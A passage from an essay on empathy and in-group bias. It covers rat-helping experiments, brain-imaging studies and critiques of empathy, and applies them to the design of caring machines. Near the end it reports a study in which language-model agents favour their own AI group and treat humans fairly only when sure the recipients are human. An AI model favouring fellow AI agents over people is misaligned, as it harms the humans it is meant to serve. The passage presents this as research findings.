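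Sng, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *A Meta‐Analysis of Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Studies*, combined 30 studies that had found stronger responses to the in-group during empathy tasks. Many of the studies had only about 20 participants. The aim was to find where in the brain such differences tend to appear, so the results don't show how often researchers looked for a difference and found none.

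### Rats raised with another strain

Human studies can't easily separate resemblance from familiarity, because most people grow up among others who look like them. Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues separated the two in rats by changing which ones lived together (*Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, 2014).

Researchers put a free rat in an arena with another rat trapped in a small container whose door opened only from outside. Each free rat had an hour a day in the arena for 12 days, and they counted how many learned to open the door. The free rats were all white Sprague-Dawleys. Some trapped rats were the same strain, and others were Long-Evans rats, which have black markings.

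| Whom the free rat had lived with | Trapped rat | Learned to free it |
|---|---|---|
| Own strain only | Stranger of its own strain | 10 of 12 |
| Own strain only | Stranger of the other strain | 4 of 16 |
| One rat of the other strain, for two weeks | That same rat | 5 of 7 |
| One rat of the other strain, then one of its own | Stranger of the other strain | 8 of 12 |
| The other strain, from birth | Stranger of the other strain | 5 of 8 |
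| The other strain, from birth | Stranger of its own strain | 1 of 8 |

The last two rows show that rats raised with the other strain usually freed strangers of that strain, but all except one left strangers of their own strain trapped. The exception was the only rat in the fostered groups that had been around its own strain after its eyes opened.

These rats were Sprague-Dawleys themselves but did not help other Sprague-Dawleys, so likeness to oneself was not enough. Resemblance still mattered, because rats that had lived for two weeks with one Long-Evans rat helped strangers of that strain. But they seem to have compared those strangers with their companion rather than with themselves. If the same held for an AI, growing up among people would matter more to whether it helped them than having a body like theirs.

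The groups were small, though, and the fostered rats were more anxious than the others. *In search of prosociality in rodents*, a review of 80 studies, found only four that examined differences between strains.

In *Neural correlates of ingroup bias for prosociality in rats*, six of eight adult rats freed a cagemate, but none of eight freed a stranger of another strain. But Breton, Eisner and colleagues (2022) found in *Neural activation associated with outgroup helping in adolescent rats* that adolescent rats helped both cagemates and strangers of another strain.

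Ruzal, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating neural circuits of social and prosocial reward in rat helping behavior*, added a divider that kept the free rat and the trapped rat apart after the door opened. Five of eight adults freed a cagemate, and four of eight freed a stranger of an unfamiliar strain. In a second experiment, 31 of 56 rats freed the trapped rat, again with no clear difference between cagemates and strangers. None of the eight rats that faced an empty container learned to open it.

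Ruzal and colleagues say the cause is unclear, but suggest that the divider may have made the released rat less threatening. In the 2014 experiments, fights were more common among rats that hadn't learned to open the door. The bias in the original test may therefore partly reflect which rats the free rat was willing to meet, rather than whose distress it responded to. Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019), in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, note that researchers also disagree about whether rats open the door out of empathy or because they want company, though the results with the divider count against company as the only motive.

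### The case against empathy

Some philosophers and psychologists think that partiality makes empathy a poor guide to right and wrong. In *Against Empathy*, Prinz (2011) calls empathy "intrinsically biased" because its purpose seems to be to align the feelings of people who are already close. He describes research in which people who empathised with one patient let her jump the queue for an organ transplant. The psychologist Paul Bloom has made a similar case.

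Prinz prefers *concern*, which is worry about someone's need and doesn't require sharing their feelings. A drug addict may feel wonderful after another dose. An onlooker who empathised might share the pleasure, while one who was concerned would worry. Prinz thinks that concern depends less on similarity and distance, and can extend to whole groups, but he doesn't spell out most of the argument for this.

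Homeostatic coupling could make an agent respond to its partner's need, as in Prinz's concern, if a simulation supplies the partner's true energy level. If the agent has to decode the partner's expression instead, it responds to how the partner seems to feel, and the addict would seem to be doing very well.

Betzler (2023), in *How the case against empathy overreaches*, replies that evidence about how empathy works doesn't by itself settle what role it should have in ethics. That seems right about people. A doctor who feels more for one patient than another can still follow the waiting list, because she also has a sense of fairness and would feel guilty about ignoring the list. A machine whose only regard for others came from likeness would have nothing comparable to correct that regard. The case against empathy is therefore stronger when applied to such a machine than to people, although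 designers can also give a machine other guides.

### Teaching the machine to read people

Misreading is probably the easier problem to fix, because a machine doesn't have to read people through its own body. Prinz points out that people with emotional deficits can learn to recognise expressions by their appearance. The machine in the first example would need only two correctly labelled observations to work out the right rule, s = 2v − 0.6. It could learn, for example, that a person shows 0.3 when their energy is 0, and that the same person shows 0 when their energy is −0.6.

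Real faces are much less regular, but developers could train a decoder on many people whose condition they knew. Learning their condition would be the hard part. A blood test can measure sugar, but for loneliness developers would mostly have to rely on self-reports, which babies can't give. For each human need that the machine lacks, developers would also have to add a variable to its drive.

A human-like body could reduce how much teaching a robot needs. Designers might match the robot's expressions to those of an average person and make it need regular rest. It would still misread anyone far from the average, such as someone with a paralysed face. Having the same kind of body also doesn't guarantee care, as the soccer fans showed.

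### Changing whom it counts

A shared upbringing might do more to determine whom an agent helps. Living with one companion for two weeks changed which strangers the rats helped, but they were already inclined to free some other rats. Yoshida and Man's uncoupled agents spent their whole training alongside a partner and still did little or nothing for it. These experiments therefore provide no evidence that a shared upbringing can create a social motive, though it may be able to direct an existing one.

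Learning whom to help from early companions could also make the motive too narrow. The fostered rats learned to help one strain and ignored another, and a robot that grew up with healthy adults might similarly ignore babies or people in wheelchairs.

Putting outsiders on the same team might correct such gaps later. *Understanding racial bias through electroencephalography* describes experiments in which participants' brains responded more to pain in the faces of people of another race when those people were teammates, or when participants paid attention to what the other person was feeling. But Deist and Fourie (2023) found limits to this in *(Not) part of the team*. They assigned 60 White South Africans to arbitrary mixed-race teams and asked how they felt about good and bad things happening to various people. Participants favoured their own team, but they still showed more empathy for White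 teammates than for other teammates.

Designers could avoid relying on likeness by attaching the coupling weight to an explicit marker for persons. The robot would then give the same weight to the baby, the nurse who overruled the robot, and everyone else.

*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test with 64 language-model agents in two groups. Each agent divided points between two recipients by choosing one of 13 options, and any option that gave more to one gave less to the other. When both groups consisted of AI agents, the agents favoured their own. When the researchers told the agents that everyone in the other group was human, the bias disappeared and their choices moved toward an even split.

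Wang and colleagues think the models absorbed group favouritism from human data, along with a separate norm of treating humans fairly. The norm depends on the agent believing it is dealing with a human, and they report that the bias can return when the agent isn't sure.

A homeostatic agent with a marker would have the same weakness. Suppose it gives each person a weight of 0.5 times its confidence that they are a person. Someone it is only 10% sure about would get a weight of 0.05. By the one-step calculation for the food-sharing task, a well-fed agent would let a hungry partner starve at any weight below about 0.10. The designers could instead require full weight for anything that might be a person, but then the robot might give as much help to a convincing chatbot as to a patient.

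The marker would also need a way to recognise people, such as the trained classifier that could switch on Byrnes's flag. A marker only for people would leave out the dog, so designers who wanted the machine to care about animals too would have to decide which ones to add and how much each should count.
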